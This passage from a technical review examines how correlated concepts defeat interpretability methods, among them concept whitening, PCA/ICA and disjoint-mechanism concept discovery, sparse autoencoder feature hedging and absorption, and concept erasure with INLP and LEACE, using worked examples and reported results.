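Concept whitening can also fail to separate concepts that look alike. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, used 9,173 photographs of 21 kinds of fruit, weed and other agricultural objects. When they plotted test images by their scores for two varieties of apple, Melrose and Fuji, concept whitening put nearly all the images in the Melrose corner of the plot. In an early layer, the five images with the highest Melrose scores were of weeds. The two varieties are hard for the network to tell apart even though no photograph is labelled with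 both.

Dai and colleagues' variant arranges the concepts in a tree. Images of a parent concept such as "apple" should also activate the axes of its varieties, and an extra loss keeps varieties of one fruit distinct but closer to each other than to other fruits. The plots look better separated, while accuracy with ResNet50 stays at about 69%, with any change well within the variation between runs. Since the variant still whitens the layer, its axes remain uncorrelated and the 37-degree limit still applies. Chen and colleagues proposed relaxing the whitening itself, but that proposal is untested.

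Researchers still use the original form of concept whitening. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies it to networks that classify a family of crystals, and again requires zero correlation between all axes. A material's physical and chemical properties are often correlated, so the same caution applies to these axes.

### Finding concepts by assuming independence

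Concept whitening starts from labelled examples, but other methods search a trained network for concepts without labels. Some of these methods rely on the concepts being uncorrelated or independent. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, asked when such a search is guaranteed to find the right concepts.

Suppose that K properties with values z = (z₁, …, z_K) generate each image, and that a trained network represents the image as e = Dz, where D is an unknown invertible matrix. A method returns a matrix M of concept directions. The concepts are identifiable if Me always equals z, except for the concepts' order and scales, which no method could recover without labels.

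Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for orthogonal directions with uncorrelated scores. It recovers the properties if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along orthogonal directions. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose scores are independent. It can recover properties whose directions aren't orthogonal, but the properties have to be independent, and at most one can have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

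Neither guarantee covers correlated concepts. In the 100-image example, PCA returns the directions u + v and u − v, with scores proportional to a + b and a − b. The first score indicates whether an image shows both concepts or neither, and the second indicates which concept appears alone. PCA returns these directions at any positive correlation, even 0.01, because A and B have the same variance. ICA cannot return A and B either, because independent scores are always uncorrelated, so the angle argument applies to them too.

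The assumption that concepts are independent remains common. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) break down the representations of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, into concepts that are each active in only a few images. They first test whether the representations line up with certain directions more than others, and find that they do for photographs but not for random noise. They then prove that their procedure finds the true concepts if the amounts of the different concepts in an image are independent. On a dataset chosen for its spurious correlation, removing background concepts raised accuracy on the worst-affected group by 22.6%. But the guarantee doesn't cover data in which backgrounds and classes are correlated.

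### Using the way concepts change an image

Leemann and colleagues assume that small changes to different concepts alter different pixels, instead of making an assumption about how often the concepts occur together. In a photograph of a bird, for example, a small change to the wings alters some pixels and a small change to the head alters others. They call this property disjoint mechanisms, and it can hold no matter how strongly wing colour and head colour correlate across photographs.

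Suppose A affects only the left half of an image and B only the right half, and the network represents them as e₁ = a + 0.5b and e₂ = b. The gradient of e₁ with respect to the pixels shows which pixels influence e₁, and these lie in both halves. Since e₁ − 0.5e₂ = a, its gradient is nonzero only in the left half. A search for combinations whose gradients don't overlap therefore recovers a and b without using their correlation.

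The method, disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA), runs this search by gradient descent. It takes the absolute gradients of all candidate concepts, scales each to length 1 and penalises any overlap. A second version, independent mechanism analysis (IMA), only requires the gradients to be orthogonal, so two concepts can affect the same pixels in different ways. This allows more kinds of concept, but the relative strengths of the concepts' effects must differ between at least two images. Without this difference, a sky divided into left and right halves could equally well be divided into upper and lower halves.

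Both guarantees assume that the network represents every property linearly and responds only to the pixels those properties change. The bird networks described earlier violate the second assumption when they predict a tail's colour from the head.

Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered scenes with six known properties, including the colours of the floor, wall and object. They made pairs of properties correlate and trained four kinds of autoencoder designed to give each property its own axis. The table shows how well each method recovered the six properties when floor and background colour correlated. A score of 1 means each discovered concept predicts exactly one property.

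| Autoencoder | Its own axes | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| BetaTCVAE | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| DipVAE | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

DMA gave the best result in 11 of the 12 combinations of autoencoder and correlated pair. Its gains over the autoencoder's own axes ranged from 2% to 29%. These gains are averaged over all six properties, so a larger improvement on the correlated pair may look small.

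In another test, Leemann and colleagues raised the correlation between the two colours step by step. The BetaVAE's own axes and ICA got worse above about 0.5, while DMA and IMA kept a steady advantage up to 0.85 and lost it beyond that. They suspect that the autoencoder had by then merged the two colours, which would leave DMA and IMA nothing to separate.

The results were weaker for an ordinary classifier trained on the same kind of scenes. With uncorrelated properties, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA 0.37. With correlated properties, DMA scored between 0.39 and 0.44 and ICA between 0.31 and 0.41. DMA is therefore the better choice for correlated concepts, but it recovered them far less completely than ICA recovered independent ones. On a bird classifier trained on CUB, DMA found a concept that ranged from black birds to white ones. This example doesn't test the guarantee, because CUB doesn't include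 the properties that generated its photographs.

Disjoint mechanisms are a more reasonable assumption for some pairs of concepts than for others. Neckties and moustaches occupy different parts of a photograph, so DMA suits them well. A beard and a person's apparent sex affect many of the same pixels, as do the shape and colour of a wing. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most real images satisfy the assumption only approximately.

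### A guarantee for weakly correlated concepts

Concepts found without labels still have to be named. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) proves how many labelled examples are enough to name them correctly. The proof assumes a representation that already has one variable, or one group of variables, for each concept, in an unknown order and on an unknown scale. Causal representation learning, which tries to recover the causes behind the data, aims to produce such representations.

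Matching each concept with the variable it correlates with most can produce wrong matches when the concepts correlate with each other. Fokkema and colleagues instead predict each concept's label from all the variables at once, with a penalty that favours using only one of them. As in the joint regression described earlier, a variable that only correlates with the right one adds nothing to the prediction when the right one is also included.

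The number of labels the proof requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts. But the proof also requires the correlation between any two variables to be below 1/14, or about 0.07. Even within that range, by the proof's formula, raising the maximum correlation from 0.036 to 0.065 multiplies the sufficient number of labels by about 60. The pair in the 100-image example has a correlation of 0.6, far above the limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

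The method works better in practice than the proof guarantees. On artificial data, it made few errors even when the variables were strongly correlated. On rendered images of moving objects, whose properties depend on one another, the simplest version matched 97% of the concepts correctly with 100 labelled examples and essentially all of them with 1,000. Matching by rank correlation got 83% and 93% right, respectively. Concept scores can still be inaccurate when the matches are correct: with 1,000 examples, the simplest version explained only 43% of the variation in the true concepts on average. A neural network explained 59% and matched the concepts equally well, but needed about 100 times as much computing time.

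The starting point is a stricter condition than the limit on correlation. Methods that separate the variables need more than a collection of ordinary images. They also need something like sequences over time, records of deliberate changes to one cause, or assumptions about how the causes combine.

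## Sparse autoencoders: correlated features merged into one latent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also searches a trained network for concepts without labels, but it assumes sparsity instead of independence, meaning that each input contains only a few of the many features the network can represent. Researchers mostly use SAEs on language models, which compute a representation for each token (a word or part of a word). In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give the example of the token "Canada", whose representation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The SAE has to recover those four directions from the sum.

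### Encoder, decoder and loss

In symbols, the encoder computes the latents' activations s from a representation z, and the decoder rebuilds z from them:

s = σ(W_enc(z − b_dec) + b_enc)

ẑ = W_dec s + b_dec

Here σ is a function such as the ReLU, and the two b terms are biases. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The number of latents, called the autoencoder's width, is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in the representation. For example, Gemma 2 2B's representations have 2,304 dimensions, and SAEs for the model often have 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

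Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λS(s)

In the standard version, S is the sum of the activations, called an L1 penalty. TopK autoencoders have no penalty and keep only the K largest activations for each token. BatchTopK autoencoders choose the largest activations across a whole batch, so K is the average number kept per token, and some tokens can use more latents than others. The average number of active latents per token is called L0.

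This loss measures only reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, not whether latents match concepts. The argument for reading latents as concepts is that if a representation is a sum of a few feature directions, one latent per feature reconstructs it accurately with few active latents. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, reports that sparsity often does produce latents that capture single concepts. But if features correlate, a latent that mixes them can improve accuracy or sparsity.

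### One latent for two features

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when an SAE has fewer latents than its data has features. They started with two features, A and B, and one latent. As in the 100-image example, A and B have orthogonal directions u and v, but here each feature adds its direction when present and nothing when absent. A occurs in 25% of inputs. The table shows what the latent learned as they changed how often B accompanies A.

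| Relation | B occurs when A is present | B occurs when A is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | A only |
| Hierarchical (B requires A) | 20% | 0% | A plus about a quarter as much B |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | A plus some B with a weak L1 penalty, A only with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | A minus some B |

Chanin and colleagues call the mixing in the last three rows feature hedging. Suppose the latent is active at a constant strength exactly when A is present. The autoencoder then outputs one fixed vector for inputs with A and another, the decoder bias, for inputs without it. The squared error is lowest when these two vectors are the averages of the two groups, so the latent's direction is the difference between the averages. The pattern method returns the same vector, which has the same fault. It includes B with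 a positive sign if B is more common when A is present, and with a negative sign if B is less common. If B is equally common in both groups, it cancels out and the decoder bias absorbs its average, 0.2v. Chanin and colleagues found exactly this bias in the independent case.

A strong L1 penalty prevents hedging in the third row for a reason separate from the difference of averages. Chanin and colleagues point out that a latent containing some B is also active when B occurs alone, which increases the penalty. In the hierarchical case B never occurs alone, and in the negative case B makes the latent less active, so a stronger penalty doesn't help in either.

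With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both features correctly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated, even with a weak penalty. Hedging in this example therefore requires both correlated features and too few latents.

### The best single direction

We can calculate the mixture exactly for a simplified autoencoder that uses one unit vector l for both encoding and decoding, without biases. Chanin and colleagues plotted its loss for a hierarchical pair in which A occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with B in 10%. The other 60% contain neither. The reconstruction of z is (z·l)l, and the average squared error is

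E‖z‖² − lᵀMl, where M = E[zzᵀ]

M is called the second-moment matrix. A occurs in 40% of inputs, B in 10%, and both together in 10%, so in the coordinates u and v its rows are (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). The error is lowest when lᵀMl is highest, which happens when l is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues solve

μ² − 0.5μ + 0.03 = 0

and the larger one is 0.430. The first row of Ml = μl then gives 0.4l₁ + 0.1l₂ = 0.430l₁, so l₂ is about 0.30 times l₁. Scaled to length 1, the best direction is 0.96u + 0.29v, which is 17 degrees away from A.

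| Latent direction | Error when A is alone (30% of inputs) | Error when both are present (10%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.96u + 0.29v | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |

The mixed latent reconstructs A with a slight error whenever A occurs alone, but this is offset because it recovers part of B when both occur. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that A usually occurs with B, the best direction becomes 0.76u + 0.65v and the latent represents the two features almost equally.

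A sparsity penalty does not prevent this. The latent is active in 40% of inputs whether it points along u or along the mixture, so L0 is the same. The average activation is 0.400 for u and 0.412 for the mixture, so an L1 penalty with a weight of 0.1 adds only about 0.001 more to the loss for the mixture than for u. The mixture's reconstruction error is 0.030 lower, which outweighs that difference. The L1 penalty also turns the best direction about 0.2 degrees further from u.

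### Absorption: when a narrower latent takes over

A hierarchical pair also causes problems when the autoencoder has enough latents. Chanin and colleagues describe a latent that seems to represent "cities in the USA" but stays inactive on "New York" and "Detroit", because a latent for the specific city is active instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) had already named this effect feature absorption.

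Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for "city in the USA" and one for "New York", and the model represents these concepts along orthogonal unit vectors u and v. An input with both concepts has the representation u + v. If the latents' decoder directions are u and v, both latents must be active to reconstruct this input, and their activations add up to 2. But if the New York latent's decoder direction is (u + v)/√2, that latent alone can reconstruct the input with an activation of 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The city latent still has the correct decoder direction, u, but its encoder direction becomes u − v, so its activation is 1 for other US cities and 0 for New York.

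*A is for Absorption* reports an example from Gemma 2 2B in which one latent appears to detect tokens that start with S but is inactive on "short". A second latent, specific to the word "short", is active instead. Its cosine similarity with a probe for "starts with S" is 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it is about five times as active on "short" as the main latent is when active, so it contributes about as much of the S direction. Chanin and colleagues found that removing this latent's contribution reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent's. The effect disappeared when they first removed the probe direction from the latent, so it came from the latent's S component.

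| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty |
| Relation needed | Any correlation, positive or negative | One feature occurs only with the other |
| Latents available | One of the features has no latent of its own | Both features have a latent |
| Encoder and decoder | Both contain the same mixture | The general latent has a gap in its encoder but a correct decoder direction; the specific latent's decoder includes the general feature |
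| Wider autoencoder | Less hedging | More absorption |

Absorption is easy to miss because people usually look at texts where a latent is active, and the texts that activate the general latent all fit its name. Someone reading a list of cities that activate it would not notice that New York is missing. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. They counted only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes its place, so their measure probably underestimates the problem.

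Since wider autoencoders have more absorption and narrower ones more hedging, changing the width alone can't solve both.

### Measuring hedging in a language model

We know which direction is correct in the two-feature example but not in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measure how much an autoencoder's existing latents change when new ones are added. They train an autoencoder, make two copies, add 64 new latents to one, and continue training both on the same text. If an old latent had partly represented a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that feature's direction. The hedging degree is the average length of the part of this change that lies in the space spanned by the new latents, minus the length expected for 64 random directions. They compare only decoder directions because absorption would change a general latent's encoder but not its decoder.

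In autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536, the hedging degree was highest at widths of 4,096 and below. It fell as the autoencoders got wider, but never reached zero. BatchTopK autoencoders hedged more than those with an L1 penalty, as one would expect if the penalty discourages mixing of positively correlated features. Layer and L0 affected hedging much less than width did.

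In one case, they added a single latent to an autoencoder with 8,192. The new latent responded to links to CSS files, which set the appearance of a web page. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to these files and other resources. The pair looks like the hierarchical case in the table, because the general latent seems to have included part of its most common special case.

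The measure's decline as the autoencoder gets wider is better evidence of hedging than its staying above zero. Sixty-four random directions in 2,304 dimensions capture about a sixth of the length of an arbitrary change. But representations vary more in some directions than in others, and trained latents probably concentrate where they vary most. The new latents could therefore capture more of an accidental change than random directions do, which would make the measure positive without any hedging.

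The measure also detects only mixing with features that the new latents pick up. In an autoencoder that already has 65,536 latents, these are probably rare features, so old latents with a low score may still be mixed with features that have no latent of their own. The score also rises with the number of latents added, up to about 250. And the new latents may themselves be mixtures, so a change in direction is not necessarily an improvement.

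A language model may not have a single correct list of features to compare latents with. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) reports that smaller autoencoders miss features that larger ones contain, but that the larger ones' latents often break down into combinations of simpler latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that latents from separate training runs match each other less closely as the number of latents grows.

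### Nested autoencoders trade absorption for hedging

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced a design named after Russian nesting dolls. It trains several autoencoders of increasing size at once, each consisting of the first m latents of the next. Every level has to reconstruct the representation without the latents outside it, and the loss adds up the levels:

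L = Σₘ βₘ(‖z − ẑₘ‖² + λSₘ)

In the original design, every weight βₘ is 1. The design discourages absorption. For example, an inner level may contain a latent for US cities but none for New York. If the city latent were inactive on New York, that level would reconstruct the token badly. The first latents therefore tend to represent general features, and later ones can add detail.

But an inner level is also a narrow autoencoder, so it hedges. If the level has no New York latent, its city latent can reduce the level's error by including some of the New York direction. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues therefore adjusted the weights to try to make the two effects cancel out.

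They tested this on one general feature with three specific ones, each present in 15% of the inputs that contain the general feature. The inner level had one latent. The general latent showed absorption when that level had a weight of 0, and hedging when that level alone determined the latent. A weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect result. But when the specific features occurred at different rates (2%, 20% and 50%), no single weight worked for all three. At the best compromise, 0.17, the general latent still included part of the most common specific feature and was less active than it should be on inputs with the rarest.

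For Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used five levels with 128 to 32,768 latents and made each level's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. A multiple of about 0.75 gives the smallest level a weight of 0.32. This version was better than ordinary autoencoders and standard nested ones at detecting labelled concepts with a few latents and at keeping concepts in separate latents, and it kept absorption low. However, higher multiples worked better on a test that removes a spurious correlation by deleting latents. They had expected this test to agree with the one for separate latents and can't explain why it didn't.

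Nesting also requires about 50% more computation and makes reconstruction less accurate, according to *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025). *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting keeps the early latents general but doesn't ensure that the same ones appear in every training run or at every sparsity level.

### Penalties on similar directions

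Korznikov and colleagues instead keep a single autoencoder and penalise latents that point in similar directions. In the absorption example, the city latent points along u and the New York latent along (u + v)/√2, so their cosine similarity is 0.71, whereas separate latents for u and v would have a cosine similarity of 0.

Comparing all pairs of 65,536 latents at every step would take too long. OrtSAE therefore divides the latents at random into eight groups, finds each latent's highest cosine with any other in its group, and averages the squares:

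penalty = average over latents i of (maxⱼ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ))²

Here wᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. The groups change at every step, so any two latents share a group about once in eight steps. Because the penalty uses the highest cosine, it doesn't push apart latents that point in opposite directions, unlike the penalty that Erogullari and colleagues use for concept vectors.

On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 70, this autoencoder reduced absorption by 65% compared with an ordinary autoencoder. Composition, in which independent features such as "red" and "square" merge into a latent for "red square", fell by 15%, and the number of distinct features rose by 9%. The autoencoder reconstructed the representations slightly less accurately than an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder but about 2% better than a nested one.

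Korznikov and colleagues criticise nested autoencoders for hedging, but their own evaluation covers absorption and composition, not hedging. Their penalty may do little to reduce hedging. The one-latent example has no second latent to compare with. Even if two latents each include 0.2 of the same missing feature, their cosine is only about 0.04. The squared cosine is 0.0015, compared with 0.5 for the absorption pair, so the penalty hardly affects this hedging.

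The penalty can also separate directions that should overlap. The word networks described earlier gave "December" and "Christmas" similar directions, and a language model may do the same with related features. An autoencoder that has to keep their latents apart would then represent at least one of the features inaccurately. The small loss in reconstruction suggests that the penalty doesn't distort most directions much. But reconstruction is a weak test of individual latents, because latents that mix features can also reconstruct well.

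Two newer variants differ in which latents they penalise. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises overlap between all pairs of latents, not just between each latent and its closest neighbour. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a second autoencoder on the latents' directions and penalises any latent whose direction that autoencoder can rebuild from a few simpler ones. This targets blends such as "red square" more directly than penalising all similar pairs alike.

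### Too few active latents

An autoencoder can have a latent for every feature and still mix features if it can't use enough latents at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from five orthogonal features, two of them active on average, with the first feature positively correlated with each of the other four. An autoencoder with five latents and an L0 (average number of active latents) of 2 learned all five features exactly. They then lowered L0 to 1.8 and trained from that correct solution. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature, but none of each other's features. When the correlations were negative instead, these latents took on a negative component of the first feature.

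If two features are present but only one latent can be active, that latent reconstructs the input better if it also includes some of the other feature. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an autoencoder trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions had an error of 4.88. When L0 is too low, the correct solution is provably not a local minimum, so training moves away from it.

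This undermines a common way of comparing autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lowest curve. At a low L0, the mixed latents would score better than the correct ones. Setting L0 too high also mixes features but leaves many latents correct, whereas setting it too low makes every latent worse. Lowering L0 from 20 to the correct value of 11 during training still led to the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong.

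Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing L0 by the average absolute cosine similarity between latents, since latents that share unwanted features become more similar. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. The latents were also best at detecting labelled concepts around that value. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100. The measure is more useful for ruling out L0 values that are much too low than for finding the best one, because for some layers it hardly changes over a wide range of L0 values. It would also be misleading for an autoencoder trained with an orthogonality penalty, which lowers the cosines directly.

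The OrtSAE comparison used L0 values from 25 to 130 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and the rebalanced nested autoencoders used an L0 of 40 in the same layer. These autoencoders differ in width or training data from those used to estimate an L0 of 200, but if that estimate also holds for them, they all had too few active latents. Their latents would then contain mixtures of features that neither remedy was designed to remove, and an analyst who steered with one of these latents would also add the other features mixed into it.

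### Tests with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger artificial test, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", and random correlations also link features. On average, 34 features are active at once. The test autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, because autoencoders for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

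The F1 score measured how well each latent detected the feature it matched best. It is 1 if the latent is active on every occurrence of the feature and nowhere else. Nested autoencoders scored highest among the autoencoders, at about 0.88, but reconstructed the data poorly. Probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97, so a linear method could detect those features accurately. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the data best, but its latents matched the features poorly. When the features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved while its latents matched the features less well.

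Strengthening the correlations between features raised the share of variance that the autoencoders explained and lowered their F1 scores. Hedging would have this effect, because latents that mix features can use the correlations to reconstruct more. But the drop in F1 was small, so the strength of these correlations probably explains little of the gap between autoencoders and probes. The hierarchies, the overlap between directions and the shortage of latents remain possible causes.

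*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial data, whose true features are known, to test whether scores that researchers report for language models correlate with how well the latents match those features. These scores include the two that gave conflicting results for rebalanced nested autoencoders.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their data as a best case, because every feature has a fixed direction, as the method assumes. They argue that an autoencoder that fails here is unlikely to work on a real language model. The data are also easier because the feature directions start out random, and a further step makes them more nearly orthogonal, regardless of which features occur together. But in the word networks, words that occurred together often had overlapping directions. An autoencoder for such a network has to separate features that occur together and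 have similar directions, and a good score on SynthSAEBench doesn't show that it can.

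## Removing a concept without damaging the ones correlated with it

Erogullari and colleagues printed a timestamp on 40% of CelebA's photographs of blond people and on 0.5% of the others, then trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair. They also pasted a white box into half of the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. The network learned to treat the timestamp as evidence of blond hair, and the researchers then tried to stop this without retraining it.

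They used a method called P-ClArC, which edits the representation each time the network processes an image. It replaces the component along the artefact's concept vector with a constant:

z′ = z + (c − z·h)h

Here h is the concept vector, scaled to length 1, and c is the average of z·h over images without the artefact. After the edit, every image has the same score along h, so later layers can't respond to differences in that score.

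Erogullari and colleagues tested the network on photographs that all had a timestamp and on clean photographs with no artefacts. The unedited network did poorly on the timestamped photographs. Editing with the ordinary pattern vector improved this only slightly and markedly reduced accuracy on the clean photographs. The network did well on both sets when edited with a vector refitted under their orthogonality penalty.

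The clean photographs contain no boxes, so removing boxes can't explain the loss of accuracy on them. Removing information about blond hair, which the network needs for its task, is a likelier cause. If 15% of the photographs show blond hair, the timestamp correlates at about 0.58 with blond hair but only about 0.30 with the box. The timestamp's pattern vector therefore also contains much of the blond-hair feature.

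The 100-image example, with its correlation of 0.6, is close to this case. Here A is the timestamp and B is blond hair. The table shows the score for B, z·v, before and after the edit.

| Image shows | Before | After removing u | After removing u + 0.6v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | −0.31 |
| A only | −1 | −1 | −1.78 |
| B only | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Neither | −1 | −1 | −0.89 |

With the mixed vector, blond people with a timestamp are no longer classified as blond. The clean images in the last two rows stay on the correct side of zero but move closer to it, so noise causes more errors. The orthogonality penalty can turn the mixed vector back into u here because u and v are orthogonal and equally strong.

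This edit is meant to stop one network from responding to the timestamp. A stricter aim is to stop anyone from predicting the concept from the representation. These aims conflict when concepts correlate, because removing u leaves b·v, from which A can still be guessed correctly in 80 of the 100 images.

### Repeated projection and its failures

*Bias in Bios* is a collection of short biographies labelled by gender and profession. Some professions are mostly male or mostly female, so a classifier that predicts profession can use gender as a shortcut. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, is meant to remove gender from a model's representations. It trains a linear probe to predict gender, deletes the direction of the probe's weights, and repeats both steps on what remains until a new probe does no better than guessing.

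In the 100-image example, the first probe finds u, and deleting u leaves b·v. A second probe can still predict A from B, so INLP also deletes v, and neither concept remains.

The first step can also go wrong. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe may use a correlated feature even when the concept's own features already give perfect accuracy. They analyse probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Suppose images with both concepts lie at u + v, images with A alone at 2u − v, and images without A at the opposite points. Probes along u and 2u + v both separate the images with A from those without it perfectly, but the margin is 1 along u and 1.34 along 2u + v, so training selects the second probe. Using B increases the margin because B agrees with A in the images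 nearest the first probe's boundary.

Deleting the direction 2u + v then damages a classifier that previously used only the coordinate along v. Its output becomes 0.8 times that coordinate minus 0.4 times the coordinate along u, so it now depends on the concept that INLP was supposed to remove.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on text classifiers trained only on examples with the same value of the concept, so the classifiers did not use the concept to begin with. A good removal method should not affect such a classifier. In one test, the task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation they tried except zero. On two collections of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

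Stopping the removal early doesn't avoid the problem. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the concept to remove was sentence length. The two labels agreed in 80% of examples, as in the 100 images. When accuracy began to drop, changing the length of a sentence changed the predicted probability by about 25%, although the original classifier had ignored length.

These results also undermine an explanation method called amnesic probing, which removes a concept and takes a drop in accuracy as evidence that the network used it. Applying it to these classifiers would have led to the conclusion that they all used the concept. Kumar and colleagues found similar faults in adversarial removal, which trains a network to perform its task while defeating a probe. Adversarial removal reduced reliance on negation but did not eliminate it, and had no significant effect with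 the tweet data.

### Least-squares concept erasure

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, which needs no repeated probing. A linear classifier's average output for a group depends only on the group's average representation. With a convex loss, such as squared error or the logistic loss, replacing each output by its group's average can't increase the average loss. So if images with and without the concept have the same average representation, no linear classifier can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues call this linear guardedness and prove that it also implies equal average representations. It is equivalent to zero covariance between the concept label and every number in the representation.

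Many transformations achieve this. LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ)

Here μ is the average representation, W is a matrix that whitens the data, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with the concept after whitening. LEACE whitens the data, finds the part that lies along those directions, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it from the original representation.

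For a concept that is present or absent, and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

r(z) = z − s(z)h, where s(z) = hᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) / (hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

Here h is the pattern vector at its original length, and Σ⁻¹h points along the weights of a least-squares classifier. LEACE uses the classifier to estimate how much of the concept is present and the pattern vector to decide what to subtract. In the 100-image example, s(z) = a and h = u + 0.6v, so

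r(z) = a·u + b·v − a(u + 0.6v) = (b − 0.6a)v

The remaining score is 0.4 for images with both concepts, −1.6 for images with only A, 1.6 for images with only B and −0.4 for images with neither. It averages zero both for the 50 images with A and for the 50 without.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers scored by a convex loss, and only on the data used to fit the eraser. Accuracy isn't a convex loss, so a linear classifier that predicts A whenever the remaining score is positive can still be right in 80 of the 100 images. A non-linear classifier can tell all four scores apart and recover A perfectly.

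*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured these gaps on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes in four image networks. After LEACE, linear probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs. Small non-linear networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

LEACE is still far less destructive than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues removed 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT, INLP deleted 360 dimensions and had not finished, while LEACE deleted 17. On the biographies, erasing gender reduced the accuracy of profession predictions from 79.3% to 77.3%. For each profession, they also compared the shares of men and women whose profession the classifier recognised. The root mean square of these differences fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier after erasure raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158, so erasing gender from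 the representation did not guarantee equal treatment.

Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to test whether language models rely on parts of speech, by erasing part-of-speech information at every layer in turn. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), which removes the directions that covary with the concept by orthogonal projection, raised the loss to 3.24. Both methods remove the linear information about parts of speech, so the difference in loss comes from collateral damage. Some of the increase under LEACE may be collateral damage too. In the 100-image example, a fixed classifier that read only b reads b − 0.6a after LEACE, so LEACE fails the test that Kumar and colleagues set for removal methods.

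### What no linear readout can recover

This damage has a lower limit, which follows from the same angle argument as for concept whitening. In the 100-image example, any score uncorrelated with A is at least 37 degrees away from B, so its correlation with B is at most

√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8

After concept A is erased, every linear readout of the representation is uncorrelated with A. If A and another concept B have correlation r, the readout's correlation with B can therefore be at most √(1 − r²). LEACE reaches this limit, which is 0.95 at r = 0.3, 0.44 at r = 0.9 and 0.14 at r = 0.99.

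The errors are spread unevenly. The next table shows how often a threshold at zero detects B correctly after adding noise with variance 1 in every direction.

| Score for B | Both concepts or neither | Exactly one concept | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| z·v, before erasure | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Best linear score after erasing A | 63% | 91% | 69% |

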